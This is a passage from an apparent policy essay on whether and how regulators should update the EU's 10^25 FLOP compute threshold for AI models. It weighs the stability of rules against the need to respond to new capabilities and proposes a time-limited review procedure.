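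Officials may also be attached to the existing number. In the experiments with Belgian, Canadian and Israeli legislators, an economic plan became much more popular when the researchers called it current policy. Nobody has tested whether Commission officials favor the 10^25 threshold for the same reason. The Commission's spokesperson publicly agreed in 2025 that the threshold should change over time, which suggests officials weren't strongly attached to it in principle.

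### The case for leaving a rule alone

A stable rule helps companies plan. Suppose a developer budgets in January for a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold falls to 5 × 10^24 in April, when the run is half finished. The developer now has duties it hadn't planned for and may not have the staff to meet. Raising the threshold causes problems too, because companies that have just paid to comply would see their rivals avoid the same expense.

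Frequent reviews also give lobbyists regular opportunities to campaign. A large company can send lawyers to two reviews a year, while a university laboratory or a small charity may not have the staff for one. Rules that are easy to revise can be loosened or repealed as well as tightened, as President Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order, including its threshold.

Expert advice may change too quickly for regulators to follow. Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different had they written a year earlier. A regulator who had adopted that earlier advice would soon have been changing the rule again. Keeping a slightly outdated threshold that everyone understood might have done less harm.

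These are good arguments against changing a number often, but waiting has drawbacks too. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work best early, before officials know much, and may achieve little once the facts are clear. They also think it can be sensible to leave the grounds for a change open, because no list could anticipate every development.

A law could keep that flexibility and still require the Commission to respond when tests show that a model below the threshold matches the dangerous abilities of models above it. The Commission could have 90 days to publish a decision, with reasons, to lower the threshold, designate that one model, or change nothing. Any new threshold could apply only to training runs that begin at least six months later, which would protect the developer with the half-finished run. If the Commission changed nothing, its reasons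 would show whether officials still believed in the old threshold or thought changing it would cost too much.
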